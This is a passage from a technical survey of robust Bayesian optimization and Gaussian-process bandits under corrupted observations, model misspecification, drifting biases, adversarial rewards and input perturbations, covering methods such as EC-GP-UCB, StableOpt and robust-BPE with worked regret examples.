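| Limit on T_c | T^(1/2) | T^(1/3) |
| The same for T = 10,000 | 100 | about 21 |
| Regret with observable σᴿ | T_c²√T | T_c^(7/2)·√T |
| Limit on T_c | T^(1/4) | T^(1/7) |
| The same for T = 10,000 | 10 | about 4 |

The paper's abstract gives the limits T^(1/2) and T^(1/3), but its appendix lists these as the ideal case and proves only the lower ones. Rougher functions reduce them further. For a function of two settings, with a Matérn kernel (ν = 5/2) and the norm bound, the limits for 10,000 evaluations are about 4 and 2.

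All these counts ignore constants, and Ψ can be large. With ten false readings, Ψ is about 10 if λ = 1 and about 1,000 if λ = 0.01.

Much of this is probably unnecessary, because the factor assumes that every false reading keeps its full weight, while an extreme one has almost none. In the last row of the earlier table, σᴿ is 1.00 and σ_uc is 1, so no correction is needed. Ezzerg and colleagues also suspect that the adaptive algorithm's weaker bound comes from their method of proof, since the algorithm performed well in their experiments.

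A cruder method has a better guarantee under the norm bound. The fixed-centre algorithm needs to know L, and a learner who knows L could simply clip every reading to the range from −L to L and run GP-UCB with wider bounds. Clipping leaves the true readings unchanged, with high probability, and turns each false one into an error of at most 2L. The Euclidean norm of the errors is then at most 2L√T_c. By the 2020 lemma of Bogunovic and colleagues, the mean shifts by at most 2L√(T_c/λ)·σ_t(x), where σ_t is the ordinary standard deviation and needs no safety factor. For λ = 1, the regret is of order

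γ_T√T + L√(T·T_c·γ_T).

For the SE kernel, ignoring constants, this is smaller than T until T_c approaches T/γ_T, which is 500 for T = 10,000 and γ_T = 20. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) reports the same √(T·T_c) growth for contextual bandits when the adversary picks the corrupted rounds in advance. Weighting may still work better in practice, because a reading of 1,000 still pulls the mean towards L after clipping, while the robust GP gives it almost no weight.

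### Student-t models and outlier removal

Older methods for extreme readings have no regret guarantees of this kind. One assumes that the noise follows a Student-t distribution, which gives very large errors a higher probability than a Gaussian does. The model can then treat an extreme reading as noise instead of fitting the function to it. In theory it can reject m arbitrarily large outliers among at least 2m observations. But its posterior has no exact formula, so the user has to approximate it. On four standard test functions, Altamirano and colleagues found that a GP with Student-t noise could match the regret of their robust GP but took orders of magnitude longer to run.

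A Student-t process is a different model that gives the function itself a heavy-tailed distribution. It has an exact formula, but it treats the errors in different readings as dependent.

Martinez-Cantin, Tee and McCourt (2017), in *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers*, found that robust regression alone often gave poor results. They used the Student-t model only to detect outliers. They set aside readings far in the tails of its predictions, then fitted an ordinary GP to the rest to choose the next input.

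Several details keep this from going wrong:

- The method waits until it has enough data to fit a reasonable model, and then repeats the check only every few rounds. If it wrongly removed the latest reading, the search would probably choose the same input again and might remove that reading too.
- Each check reclassifies all the readings, so a point that looked like an outlier can return once the model has improved.
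- If the check flags more than half of the data, the user knows that it has failed.

*ODBO* (2022) applied the method to directed protein evolution, where experimental outliers are unavoidable.

Outlier removal is nearly a special case of the robust GP. As s approaches zero, the weight drops from 1 to 0 at the edge of the plateau. This completely excludes extreme readings, but it also excludes any true reading that falls outside the plateau.

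### Experiments

Ezzerg and colleagues compared their two algorithms against GP-UCB, a Student-t process and outlier removal. They set the number of false readings to about T^(1/3), more than the limits they had proved for either algorithm.

The first test used the Forrester function, a standard problem with one variable, and averaged results over 10 runs. Without corruption, both robust algorithms had nearly the same regret as GP-UCB over 30 rounds, and slightly less than the other two methods. In the corrupted runs, an adversary that knew the optimum reported low values near the optimum and high values far from it, starting with the earliest eligible readings. Over 100 rounds, GP-UCB had the highest regret, and the adaptive robust algorithm had low regret. Outlier removal also did well, and it beat the adaptive algorithm in some runs with extremely large falsifications.

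In the second test, the search tuned the learning rate and weight decay of an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Over 150 rounds, about five simulated crashes each recorded an accuracy of −2. GP-UCB became too conservative and avoided good regions, while the robust algorithms and outlier removal handled the crashes well. The evidence is limited because each method ran with a single random seed. The crashes are also easy to filter out, since real accuracy can't be negative, and an engineer could delete those runs by hand.

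The third test optimized 36 parameters of a controller for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. No method had converged by the end. The robust algorithms did slightly better than GP-UCB, while the Student-t process and outlier removal did clearly worse. Ezzerg and colleagues suggest that with so many dimensions, outlier removal discards many normal readings. The main text describes this test as having 800 rounds and false rewards of 1,000, but the appendix gives 300 rounds and false rewards of −1,000.

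Outlier removal did about as well as the robust algorithms in two of the three tests, but nobody has proved a regret bound for it.

### Heavier tails and weaker updates

Two methods from 2026 are also called robust, but neither limits how far one false reading can move the mean. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1, which reduces the effect of each reading on the model. For a GP, this is equivalent to replacing the noise variance λ with λ/α for every reading, true or false. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, a first reading of 1,000 moves the mean by 91 instead of 500. The method is meant for a different problem, overconfidence in the region the model samples most. The practical version lowers α when prediction errors are larger than the model predicts, but the paper has no regret theorem for a changing α.

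*Robust Bayesian Optimization with Q-Exponential Surrogates* (Suwandi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary GP formulas for μ and σ but gives the predictions heavier tails, controlled by a parameter q. The confidence multiplier becomes Λ^(1/q), where Λ is the square of the usual multiplier. If Λ = 30, the multiplier is 5.5 for q = 2 (the Gaussian case), 9.7 for q = 1.5 and 30 for q = 1. A false reading still shifts the mean in proportion to its size, but the search explores more widely and is less likely to stay in the wrong region. The regret bound assumes that the heavier-tailed predictions are valid and does not include an adversary.

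They tested the method on tuning an antenna array, with four parameters, 100 evaluations and 10 runs. Under bursts of extreme noise, the method reached a signal quality of 8.0 decibels with q = 1.5, compared with 7.3 for the best competing method and 7.0 for GP-UCB. With q = 0.5, the UCB version explored too much and reached only 7.0. The comparison did not include a robust conjugate GP.

### When nobody knows how many readings are false

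The theorems of Ezzerg and colleagues require T_c as an input, but a user rarely knows it. In their experiments, they estimated it in each round by counting the readings outside the plateau. They also got good results by setting T_c to zero in the multiplier and relying on the weights alone.

Neither choice has a guarantee. The count misses every false reading on the plateau, so an adversary can keep the estimate at zero by making every false reading plausible. The count can also be too high. One of their rules sets L so that 95% of the readings are within L of the median, which leaves about 5% outside a plateau centred there, even if every reading is true.

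Their software also rescales the readings to mean zero and variance one before fitting the model. If 99 readings are near 0.5 and one is 1,000, a true difference of 0.3 between two settings shrinks to 0.003 after rescaling. The fitted kernel and noise level may make up for this, but the largest falsifications in the experiments were around 1,000, so the results provide little evidence about arbitrarily large errors.

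As with the budget C, a user can instead set T_c deliberately high and accept more regret. With A = 3, allowing for 25 false readings adds 15 to the multiplier.

No method can avoid this choice entirely. In the earlier two-option example, the adversary falsified at most 8,000 of a million readings, each by only 0.25, and defeated a learner who did not know the budget.

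## Small errors in every observation

A slightly miscalibrated camera adds a small error to every reading. If each error is at most ε, the errors over T rounds can add up to εT, so the corruption budget C must grow with T to cover them. For GP-UCB with widened bounds, setting C = εT makes the corruption term C√(Tγ_T) equal to εT·√(Tγ_T). With T = 10,000, γ_T = 20 and constants set to 1, this term is below T only if ε is below about 0.002.

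Limiting the size of each error prevents the adversary from hiding a peak with a few large falsifications, which allows much better bounds. Whether regret can still grow more slowly than T depends on whether the error can differ between inputs.

### Two inputs that both read zero

Suppose one of two inputs is worth +ε and the other −ε. The learner knows ε but not which input is better, and the readings have no noise. The adversary lowers every reading at the better input by ε and raises every reading at the worse one by ε, so every reading is zero.

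The readings are the same whichever input is better, so the learner cannot use them to choose between the inputs. If the learner samples the first input n times and the second T − n times, the regret is 2ε(T − n) if the first is better and 2εn if the second is. These add to 2εT, so at least one is εT or more. Choosing at random does not help, because the expected regrets in the two cases also add to 2εT. With ε = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 500 in at least one of the two cases.

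The adversary here adds the same error for a given input in every round and never reacts to the learner, so a fixed calibration fault would do the same damage.

### When the model is slightly wrong

Errors of this kind also arise when the readings are correct but the model is not. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true function may violate the norm bound B, but that some function f̃ satisfying the bound is within ε of it at every input. A reading is then

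y_t = f̃(x_t) + m(x_t) + noise, with |m(x)| ≤ ε.

The function m is the part of the true function that the model cannot represent. It can come from a kernel that is poorly chosen or too smooth. For example, a function with a sharp corner has infinite norm under the SE kernel, although smooth functions can approximate it very closely. Under the SE kernel, every continuous function satisfies the assumption for any ε above zero if B is large enough, so a user can make ε smaller by accepting a larger B.

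The confidence bounds have to allow for m. By the mean-shift lemma behind the widened bounds, it is enough to cover the Euclidean norm of the errors, which is at most ε√t after t readings. Bogunovic and Krause therefore evaluate the input with the highest value of

μ_{t−1}(x) + (β_t + ε√t/√λ) σ_{t−1}(x).

This algorithm is called EC-GP-UCB, where EC stands for "enlarged confidence". With λ = 1, the enlargement adds at most about 3.4·εT√γ_T to the regret, by the usual bound on the sum of the widths. The other terms are the same as in ordinary GP-UCB.

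With ε = 0.01, T = 10,000 and γ_T = 20, the enlargement adds at most 1 to the multiplier and about 1,500 to the regret bound. A budget of C = εT = 100 would add 100 to the multiplier and about 152,000 to the bound, making the bound useless if f ranges from 0 to 1. The proof uses only the size of each error, so the smaller bound also holds against an adversary who chooses a new error in every round after seeing the input.

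### How errors add up across inputs

The new term is larger than the unavoidable εT by a factor of √γ_T. This factor appears because predictions combine readings from many inputs, and the errors in those readings can all shift a prediction in the same direction.

Suppose f is a linear function of 100 variables, and the learner measures the effect of each variable separately with an error of ε. To predict f at an input where every variable is either +0.1 or −0.1, the learner adds up the measured effects, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1, so the prediction can be wrong by 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε. The learner could measure f at that input directly, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ such inputs, too many to check. Lattimore and colleagues proved in 2020 that when a linear problem with d variables has many more inputs than variables, regret of order ε√d·T is unavoidable. For the linear kernel, γ_T is about d log T,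 so no algorithm can remove the factor √γ_T for every kernel.

For some kernels it can be removed, because a reading is informative mainly about nearby inputs. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) proves a regret bound of √(Tγ_T) + εT, up to logarithmic factors, for a class that includes the Matérn kernels. The algorithm divides the domain into regions, fits a separate model to each, and halves a region along every axis once it contains enough readings.

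For a Matérn kernel, a region with sides of length ρ splits after ρ^(−2ν) readings. With ν = 5/2, it splits after 32 readings if its sides are 1/2 and after 1,024 if they are 1/4. The function looks simpler in a small region, and the splitting rule keeps the information gain within each region logarithmic, which limits how much errors can add up. The confidence bounds use ε√N, where N is the number of readings in the region.

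For a function of two variables with ν = 5/2 and T = 10,000, √γ_T is about 3.7, ignoring constants, so the error term shrinks by roughly that factor. The improvement is larger for rough functions of many variables, where γ_T grows almost in proportion to T. For those functions, the older error term exceeds T unless ε is below about 1/√T.

### When ε is unknown

Both of these algorithms need ε as an input. Bogunovic and Krause also give Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling, which does not. Like Robust GP Phased Elimination, it samples the most uncertain inputs in episodes of doubling length and, after each episode, drops inputs that look inferior. But it does not force repeated sampling of the same input, and it uses ordinary confidence bounds that do not account for ε.

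These bounds may be wrong, so the algorithm can drop the best input. But the errors in an episode can make it misrank only inputs with similar values. With λ = 1, the proof shows that each episode keeps at least one input whose value is within about 3.5·ε√γ_T of the best input available before that episode. The number of episodes grows only as log T, so the regret bound matches that of EC-GP-UCB up to logarithmic factors.

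Those factors can be large in practice. A search of 10,000 rounds has 13 eliminations. Under the proof's bound with γ_T = 20, they can lower the best remaining value by up to about 200ε in total, or 0.2 for ε = 0.001.

Not knowing ε increases regret much less than not knowing a corruption budget. An adversary with a budget can concentrate it on the few observations in an early episode and make the algorithm eliminate an input that is far better than the rest. When each error is at most ε, a mistaken elimination adds about as much regret per round as the errors could have caused anyway, apart from the factors above.

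Elimination requires a fixed set of inputs. If the available inputs change at random from round to round, Bogunovic and Krause instead run several copies of EC-GP-UCB, each with a different guess for ε. For T = 10,000 and γ_T = 20, there are four copies, with guesses of about 0.22, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.03. In each round, a master algorithm uses the copy with the smallest regret bound for the number of rounds it has run so far. It drops a copy if its rewards fall further behind another copy's than its own bound allows. The resulting regret is nearly the same as when ε is known.

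### Cancelling a shared error

The two-input argument works because the error lowers one reading and raises the other. If the error in each round were the same for every input, it would cancel when the learner compared two inputs.

Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, study readings of the form

y_t = f(x_t) + b_t + noise,

where the adversary sets the bias b_t before the learner chooses x_t. The bias can be large in every round. One of their examples is a gas detector that measures the output of a free-electron laser. As the signal grows, the detector needs a different amplification, and each adjustment can shift all later readings.

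No learner can recover the level of f from such data, since adding 1 to f and subtracting 1 from every bias leaves the readings unchanged. To find the best input, however, the learner needs only the differences between inputs. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two inputs x and x′ and gets only a noisy comparison of them, as when a person says which of two answers is better. Kirschner and Krause use comparisons that are numbers, with an average of f(x) − f(x′), and construct them from biased readings in two ways:

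- The two-point method evaluates both inputs in random order and subtracts the reading at x′ from the reading at x.
- The one-point method tosses a coin and evaluates only one of them. It records twice the reading if the coin picks x, and minus twice the reading if it picks x′.

Suppose f(x) = 0.9 and f(x′) = 0.6, there is no noise, and the bias is 5.0 in one round and 5.2 in the next. The one-point method uses only the first of these rounds.

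| Method | Coin toss | Readings | Recorded difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point | x first | 5.9 at x, 5.8 at x′ | 0.1 |
| Two-point | x′ first | 6.1 at x, 5.6 at x′ | 0.5 |
| One-point | x | 5.9 at x | 11.8 |
| One-point | x′ | 5.6 at x′ | −11.2 |

Both methods give estimates that average 0.3, the true difference, but the one-point method is far noisier. If the biases stay like this, reaching a typical error of 0.1 takes about 4 pairs of readings with the two-point method and about 13,000 single readings with the one-point method.

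The order must be random because, if the learner always tried x first, an adversary could raise the bias by 0.4 for the second reading of each pair, and x would always look worse by 0.1. For the same reason, the adversary must fix both biases of a pair before the learner chooses either input. The one-point method allows an adversary who reacts to every earlier reading.

**The estimator.** The algorithm looks for a function whose differences match the recorded ones. It minimizes

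Σ_s (f(x_s) − f(x′_s) − d_s)² + λ‖f‖²,

where d_s is the recorded difference in comparison s and ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm. The solution has the same form as the GP posterior mean, with a kernel for pairs in place of the usual one. The similarity between pairs (x, x′) and (z, z′) is k(x, z) − k(x, z′) − k(x′, z) + k(x′, z′).

For two unrelated inputs and λ = 1, n comparisons that average 0.3 give estimates of +0.3n/(2n + 1) and −0.3n/(2n + 1). These estimates are +0.1 and −0.1 after one comparison and approach +0.15 and −0.15 as n grows. The true values are 0.9 and 0.6, so the estimates approach the correct difference but not the correct values.

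In each round, the algorithm takes the input with the highest estimate as its favourite. It then chooses a challenger and a probability of comparing the two, and if it doesn't compare them, it plays the favourite. It chooses the challenger and the probability together by minimizing the squared expected regret divided by the expected information from the comparison. This method, called information-directed sampling, tends to select challengers that could plausibly be better than the favourite and whose difference from it is still uncertain.

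**The guarantee.** With the one-point method, regret is of order

(C_max + R)·γ_T√T,

where C_max is the largest possible bias and R measures the noise. The bias acts like extra noise, so its total can grow in proportion to T while regret grows more slowly, provided γ_T√T does. The two-point method replaces C_max with D_max, a limit on the difference between the two biases of a pair. The biases themselves can then drift without limit. The learner has to know C_max or D_max to set the confidence bounds.

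Kirschner and Krause tested the algorithm on a standard two-variable function with 900 possible inputs, repeating each test 50 times. When the bias drifted steadily downwards with a periodic swing, the regret of GP-UCB and the one-point method grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the two-point method was unaffected. In the other test, a simulated instrument recalibrated itself whenever its recent average left a narrow range. GP-UCB did about as well as the two-point method in that test, although GP-UCB has no guarantee against this kind of bias.

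The two-point method can fail when the error depends on the input. Suppose readings at the input worth 0.9 are always 0.2 too low and readings at the input worth 0.6 are always 0.2 too high. The readings are then 0.7 and 0.8, so the method records a difference of −0.1 whichever input it measures first. More comparisons only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. The same would happen with human judgments if all raters favoured longer answers. Subtraction removes only the error that the two inputs share, and the two-input argument applies to the rest.

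### Rewards that change every round

A recorded value can also change because the reward itself has changed. In adversarial kernelized bandits, the environment chooses a new function f_t in every round, and the learner receives f_t(x_t). The kernel and the norm bound B restrict each function, but nothing else limits how much the function changes between rounds.

There may be no single best input to find, so regret compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight:

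max_x Σ_t f_t(x) − Σ_t f_t(x_t).

Suppose one input gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and another does the reverse. Over 1,000 rounds, either input alone gives a total of 500, so a learner who gets 500 has zero regret relative to the best fixed input. A learner who knew the pattern could switch every round and get 1,000. Work on non-stationary bandits measures regret against this stricter benchmark, but *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits* notes that such work has to limit how much the function varies.

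*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Adversarial Kernelized Bandits* (May 2026) extends an older bandit algorithm, Exp3, to kernels. Its environment can react to all earlier rounds but must choose f_t without seeing x_t. After setting up a finite grid of inputs and a fixed distribution for exploration, kernelized Exp3 repeats four steps:

1. It draws an input at random, usually according to the current weights and occasionally from the exploration distribution.
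2. From the single reward it receives, it estimates the whole function f_t. For unrelated inputs, this means dividing the reward by the probability of drawing that input and estimating zero everywhere else. The kernel also spreads the estimate to similar inputs.
3. It adds a bonus that offsets the bias from a regularizer, which keeps the estimates from becoming too large.
4. It adds the result to each input's running total and sets the new weights in proportion to exp(η × total), where η is a small learning rate.

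As an example of step 2, suppose two unrelated inputs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and current rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. Ignoring the regularizer, the estimates are 0.56 and 0 if the algorithm draws the first input. If it draws the second, they are 0 and 6. Averaged over the draw, the estimates equal the current rewards, even though the algorithm sees only one of them.

Regret is of order √(Tγ_T), up to logarithmic factors. Ma and Scarlett proved this rate nearly optimal for a single fixed function. With two settings and a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the regret grows as T^0.64. Takemori and Sato's 2021 algorithm had a bound of T^0.9. Chatterji and colleagues reached T^0.7 in 2019, but only for functions consisting of a single kernel bump.

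The constants are still large. For B = 1, γ_T = 20 and 100 inputs, the theorem bounds regret over 10,000 rounds at about 9,500, compared with a largest possible regret of 20,000. The method is also slow, because each round takes about |X|³ operations for a grid of |X| inputs. A continuous search over two settings for 10,000 rounds needs about 10,000 grid points, which means about 10¹² operations per round. A faster version in the same paper approximates the kernel and reduces the operations per round to about |X|γ_T² + γ_T³, or roughly four million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

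### A different promise

A learner can have small regret in this setting and still miss the best input of the true function. Suppose one input has a true value of 0.9, but an adversary changes its recorded value to 0.5 in every round, while another input is correctly recorded as 0.6. If f_t is the function of recorded values, the second input is the best fixed choice, and kernelized Exp3 moves towards it, as its guarantee requires. Its regret on the true values is then 0.3 in nearly every round. In the earlier example where both inputs are recorded as zero, every learner has zero adversarial regret, but the true regret can be εT.

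Measuring regret with recorded instead of true values changes it by at most 2C under a corruption budget C, and by up to 2εT when every observation can be off by ε. Kernelized Exp3 therefore has a true regret of at most about √(Tγ_T) + 2εT, without needing to know ε. This bound requires noise-free readings, an adversary who sets the errors before the random draw, and falsified functions that still satisfy the norm bound. Under these conditions the error term has no √γ_T factor, even for the linear kernel, because the errors must be functions that the kernel can represent.

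If the error in each round is the same for every input, it cancels in f_t(x) − f_t(x_t), so the two kinds of regret are equal.

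## Choosing points that stay good when the input is perturbed

An adversary can also leave the readings alone and change the input after the search recommends it, much as a worn valve changes the gas pressure. The learner then needs an input whose neighbours are good too.

### Guaranteed values

Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two inputs, and let the perturbation radius ξ be the farthest the adversary can move the final choice. The guaranteed value of an input x is the lowest value within reach:

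V(x) = min f(x′) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ξ.

The robust optimum x*_ξ is the input with the highest guaranteed value V(x), so finding it is a max-min problem. The robust regret of x is V(x*_ξ) − V(x). When ξ = 0, the robust optimum and robust regret are the ordinary optimum and simple regret.

Suppose f has two triangular peaks and is zero elsewhere. The narrow peak has height 1 and falls to zero 0.05 from its center. The broad one has height 0.8 and falls to zero 0.3 from its center.

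| Radius ξ | Guaranteed value at the narrow top | Guaranteed value at the broad top |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The broad peak becomes the better choice once ξ exceeds about 0.012. At ξ = 0.06, the top of the narrow peak has an ordinary regret of 0 and a robust regret of 0.64.

The robust optimum need not be at a peak of f. If f rises gradually to 0.9 and then drops abruptly to zero, the robust optimum lies at least ξ before the drop.

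GP-UCB ends up at the narrow peak. As it samples the top of the broad peak, the upper bound there falls towards 0.8, while the upper bound at the top of the narrow peak never falls below 1. More rounds only concentrate the search further on the narrow peak.

Running GP-UCB and then picking the input with the best guaranteed value from the fitted model may be unreliable, because the model may be inaccurate at the points that determine that value. The guaranteed value of the broad top depends on points 0.06 away from it, where f is 0.64, and GP-UCB stops sampling those points as soon as their upper bounds fall below 1.

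### StableOpt

Bogunovic and colleagues designed StableOpt for this problem in 2018. Each round has three steps:

1. For every input x, the algorithm finds the lowest upper confidence bound within distance ξ. It takes the input where this number is highest as the centre x_t.
2. Within distance ξ of the centre, it finds the input z_t with the lowest lower confidence bound.
3. It evaluates f at z_t, not at x_t, and updates the model.

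The first step is optimistic, like GP-UCB, and the second is pessimistic. After the last round, the algorithm reports the centre whose neighbourhood had the highest minimum lower bound when that centre was chosen.

For example, suppose there are two possible centres, A and B, and the adversary can either leave the input unchanged or move it to one of two edges. The table gives the confidence bounds.

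| Centre | Left edge | No shift | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

GP-UCB would evaluate A, which has the highest upper bound, 1.1. StableOpt compares the lowest upper bounds, 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so it picks B as the centre. It then evaluates B's left edge, where the lower bound is only 0.3, to check whether B is as vulnerable to perturbation as that bound allows.

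During the search, the learner chooses z_t to simulate an adversary and evaluates f at exactly that input. Only the final recommendation is subject to a real perturbation. The method therefore suits a user who has precise control over the input while tuning, for instance in a simulator or on a test bench, but loses some of that control afterwards.

If a real adversary moved the chosen input in every trial, the learner might never evaluate the best input. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, worth 0 and 1, where the adversary moves every choice to the input worth 0.

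### Why the gap between the bounds limits robust regret

The proof follows the one for GP-UCB. If the confidence bounds hold, then

V(x*_ξ) ≤ lowest upper bound near x*_ξ ≤ lowest upper bound near x_t ≤ upper bound at z_t.

The second inequality holds because step 1 picked the centre where this number is highest, and the third because z_t is one of the inputs near x_t. In the other direction,

V(x_t) ≥ lowest lower bound near x_t = lower bound at z_t.

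Subtracting the two shows that the robust regret of x_t is at most the gap between the bounds at z_t, which is 2β_tσ_{t−1}(z_t). In the example, the gap at B's left edge is 0.6, so B's robust regret is at most 0.6. As with GP-UCB, the regret can be large only if the model is uncertain at z_t, which is the input the algorithm evaluates. If it evaluated the centre instead, the uncertainty at the edge might remain.

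With λ = 1, the average gap over T rounds is at most about 3.4·β_T√(γ_T/T), by the usual bound on the sum of the widths. The learner doesn't know V(x*_ξ), but it is the same in every round, so the centre with the highest guaranteed lower bound has the smallest provable regret, which is at most the average gap.

As with GP-UCB, this bound is of order γ_T/√T when the function's norm is at most B, and close to √(γ_T/T) when the function is a random draw from a known GP.

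### Uncontrolled conditions and groups

The same algorithm can protect against conditions that the user controls during tuning but not afterwards. Suppose x is the feed rate of a laser cutter and θ is the thickness of the metal sheet. While tuning, the operator can choose the sheets, but in production the machine has to cut whatever arrives. The goal is then to solve

max over x of min over θ of f(x, θ).

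StableOpt finds the minimum upper bound over all θ for each x and picks the x where this minimum is highest. It then picks the θ with the lowest lower bound for that x and evaluates the pair. If the user has an estimate of θ, the minimum can be taken over only the values close to that estimate.

Another version divides the inputs into groups and looks for the group whose worst member has the highest value. The algorithm picks the group whose lowest upper bound is highest, then evaluates the member of that group with the lowest lower bound.

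These versions need no new proof because the theorem allows any function as the distance. For groups, the distance is 0 between members of the same group and 1 otherwise, and the radius is 0. The adversary can then move the chosen point to any member of its group but not outside it.

*Bayesian Optimization for Min Max Optimization* (2021) adapts two established rules for choosing trials, Entropy Search and Knowledge Gradient, to problems with a finite set of uncontrolled conditions. Entropy Search picks the trial expected to reveal the most about the optimum, and Knowledge Gradient picks the one expected to improve the final recommendation the most.

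### Tests of StableOpt

Bogunovic and colleagues compared StableOpt with up to four simpler methods, all with a confidence multiplier of 2:

- GP-UCB, which ignores perturbations.
- Maximin-GP-UCB, which picks the same kind of centre as StableOpt but evaluates the centre itself.
- Stable-GP-UCB, which samples like GP-UCB but reports a point by StableOpt's rule.
- Stable-GP-Random, which samples at random and also reports by StableOpt's rule.

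| Task | What the adversary chooses | Averaged over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of two variables | A shift of up to 0.5 | 100 runs | StableOpt had much lower robust regret than the others |
| Chlorophyll in Lake Zürich | A shift within a rectangle of depth and length | 100 runs | Stable-GP-UCB led early, but only StableOpt ended near the robust optimum |
| Robot pushing an object | Which of two targets counts | 30 pairs of targets | StableOpt led after the first few rounds |
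| Recommending a group of movies | Which movie in the group counts | 500 users | Only StableOpt found the best group |

The polynomial has a global maximum of 20.82, but shifting the input by 0.5 from there can lower the value to −22.34. At the robust optimum, which is in a different part of the domain, the worst such shift gives −4.33. In the later rounds of the 100-round searches, the simpler methods reported points near the global maximum, with a robust regret of about 18.

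The movie task used ratings of 1,682 films, sorted into 80 groups. The goal was to find a group in which the user would like even the worst film. The test compared StableOpt only with GP-UCB and Maximin-GP-UCB. StableOpt and Maximin-GP-UCB used the same rule to report a group in this test, so StableOpt's advantage came from its sampling rule. It selected the film with the lowest lower bound for the user to rate, while Maximin-GP-UCB selected the one with the lowest upper bound.

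The experimenters helped all the methods with the model. For the polynomial, they fitted the kernel to 500 extra function values, five times as many as the search used. A user who can evaluate the function only a limited number of times could not do that, and a badly fitted kernel can make the confidence bounds wrong.

In *Robust expected improvement for Bayesian optimization*, Christianson and Gramacy (2023) show a similar failure in expected improvement, another standard rule for choosing trials. They minimized a function with a narrow, deep trough and a wider, slightly shallower one. After ten initial readings, the rule concentrated its next ten trials at the tip of the narrow trough. Their method computes the worst nearby prediction for each input tried so far, fits a second GP to these values, and uses that GP to choose the next trial.

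Comparisons between such methods depend on when the experimenter measures regret. An ordinary search can evaluate a point near the robust optimum early and then settle on a different one. *Robust Entropy Search for Safe Efficient Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore warns against scoring methods by the best point found so far, because that score would hide the later move away from the optimum.

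### Narrow valleys

Proofs of the lower bounds for ordinary search use a flat function with a narrow bump hidden somewhere in it. That construction fails here because the adversary can push any choice off the bump, so every input has about the same guaranteed value. Bogunovic and colleagues hid a narrow valley instead. If the function's value at the bottom is −2η, that is also the guaranteed value of every input within ξ of the bottom.

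A very narrow valley can therefore make a wide region unsafe. With one variable between 0 and 1 and ξ = 0.06, a valley 0.001 wide makes an interval of length 0.12 unsafe. To be sure an input is safe, the learner has to check about 120 places where a valley could be. If the noise has standard deviation R, it needs about R²/η² readings at each place. For R = 0.1 and η = 0.05, that is about 4 readings per place and 480 in total, ignoring constants.

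As in ordinary search, the norm bound B limits how narrow a valley of a given depth can be. To reach a robust regret of η with d variables, the learner needs at least this many readings, up to constants that depend on ξ and d:

- For the SE kernel, (R²/η²)·(log(B/η))^(d/2).
- For the Matérn kernel, (R²/η²)·(B/η)^(d/ν).

With two settings and ν = 5/2, halving the target η requires about seven times as many readings.

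Cai and Scarlett pointed out that the bound proved in 2018 applies only to learners who must succeed with a probability very close to one. In the one-variable example, the valley spoils only 12% of the inputs, so a learner who recommends a random input without taking any readings has an 88% chance of being right. With three variables, a ball of radius 0.06 fills only 0.09% of the domain, so a random guess almost always succeeds.

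Cai and Scarlett removed this weakness by making safe inputs rare. In a simplified version with ξ = 0.06, the function is 0 between 0.41 and 0.59 and −2η everywhere else. Only inputs between 0.47 and 0.53 stay out of the low region under every perturbation of size up to ξ, so the learner should recommend one of them.

But there may also be a narrow spike down to −4η somewhere between 0.47 and 0.53. If there is, every input in that range is within 0.06 of the spike and guarantees only −4η, so the learner should choose an input far away, which guarantees −2η. No recommendation is right in both cases, and the learner can tell the cases apart only by sampling every place where the spike might be.

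With this construction, the same lower bounds hold for any learner that must succeed with probability above 2/3. The required number of readings also grows with log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Reducing δ from 10% to 0.1% triples this logarithm.

### Robust-BPE

StableOpt's upper bound nearly matches these limits for the SE kernel, but not for the Matérn kernel. With the Matérn kernel, if d is at least 2ν, γ_T/√T does not shrink as the search gets longer, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

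In March 2026, Ma and colleagues closed most of this gap with robust-BPE, where BPE stands for "batched pure exploration". It adapts an elimination algorithm for ordinary search. At first every input is a candidate, and each batch has four steps:

1. The algorithm lists all inputs within distance ξ of any remaining candidate.
2. It plans the batch by repeatedly picking the input on this list with the largest σ. It takes no readings until the plan is complete.
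3. It takes the readings and fits a GP to this batch alone.
4. For each candidate, it finds the lowest upper bound and the lowest lower bound within distance ξ. It drops a candidate if its lowest upper bound is below the highest of the lowest lower bounds.

The list in step 1 includes inputs that the algorithm would no longer recommend. If the broad top is still a candidate, the points 0.06 away from it remain on the list even if they are no longer candidates, because they determine its guaranteed value. Ma and colleagues also give a version with a shorter list, which leaves out an input if the bounds show that it cannot be the worst point near any candidate.

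For T = 10,000, the batches can grow from about 100 readings to 1,000, 3,200 and 5,600, followed by a short remainder. Planning each batch in advance removes the factor √γ_T from the confidence multiplier, as in phased elimination for corrupted observations.

Robust-BPE's bound on robust regret is of order √(γ_T/T), ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with γ_T/√T for StableOpt. With γ_T = 20, T = 10,000 and constants of 1, the bounds are about 0.045 and 0.2. For two input variables and a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, robust-BPE needs about 630 times as many rounds to reduce its bound tenfold, while StableOpt needs about 46,000 times as many.

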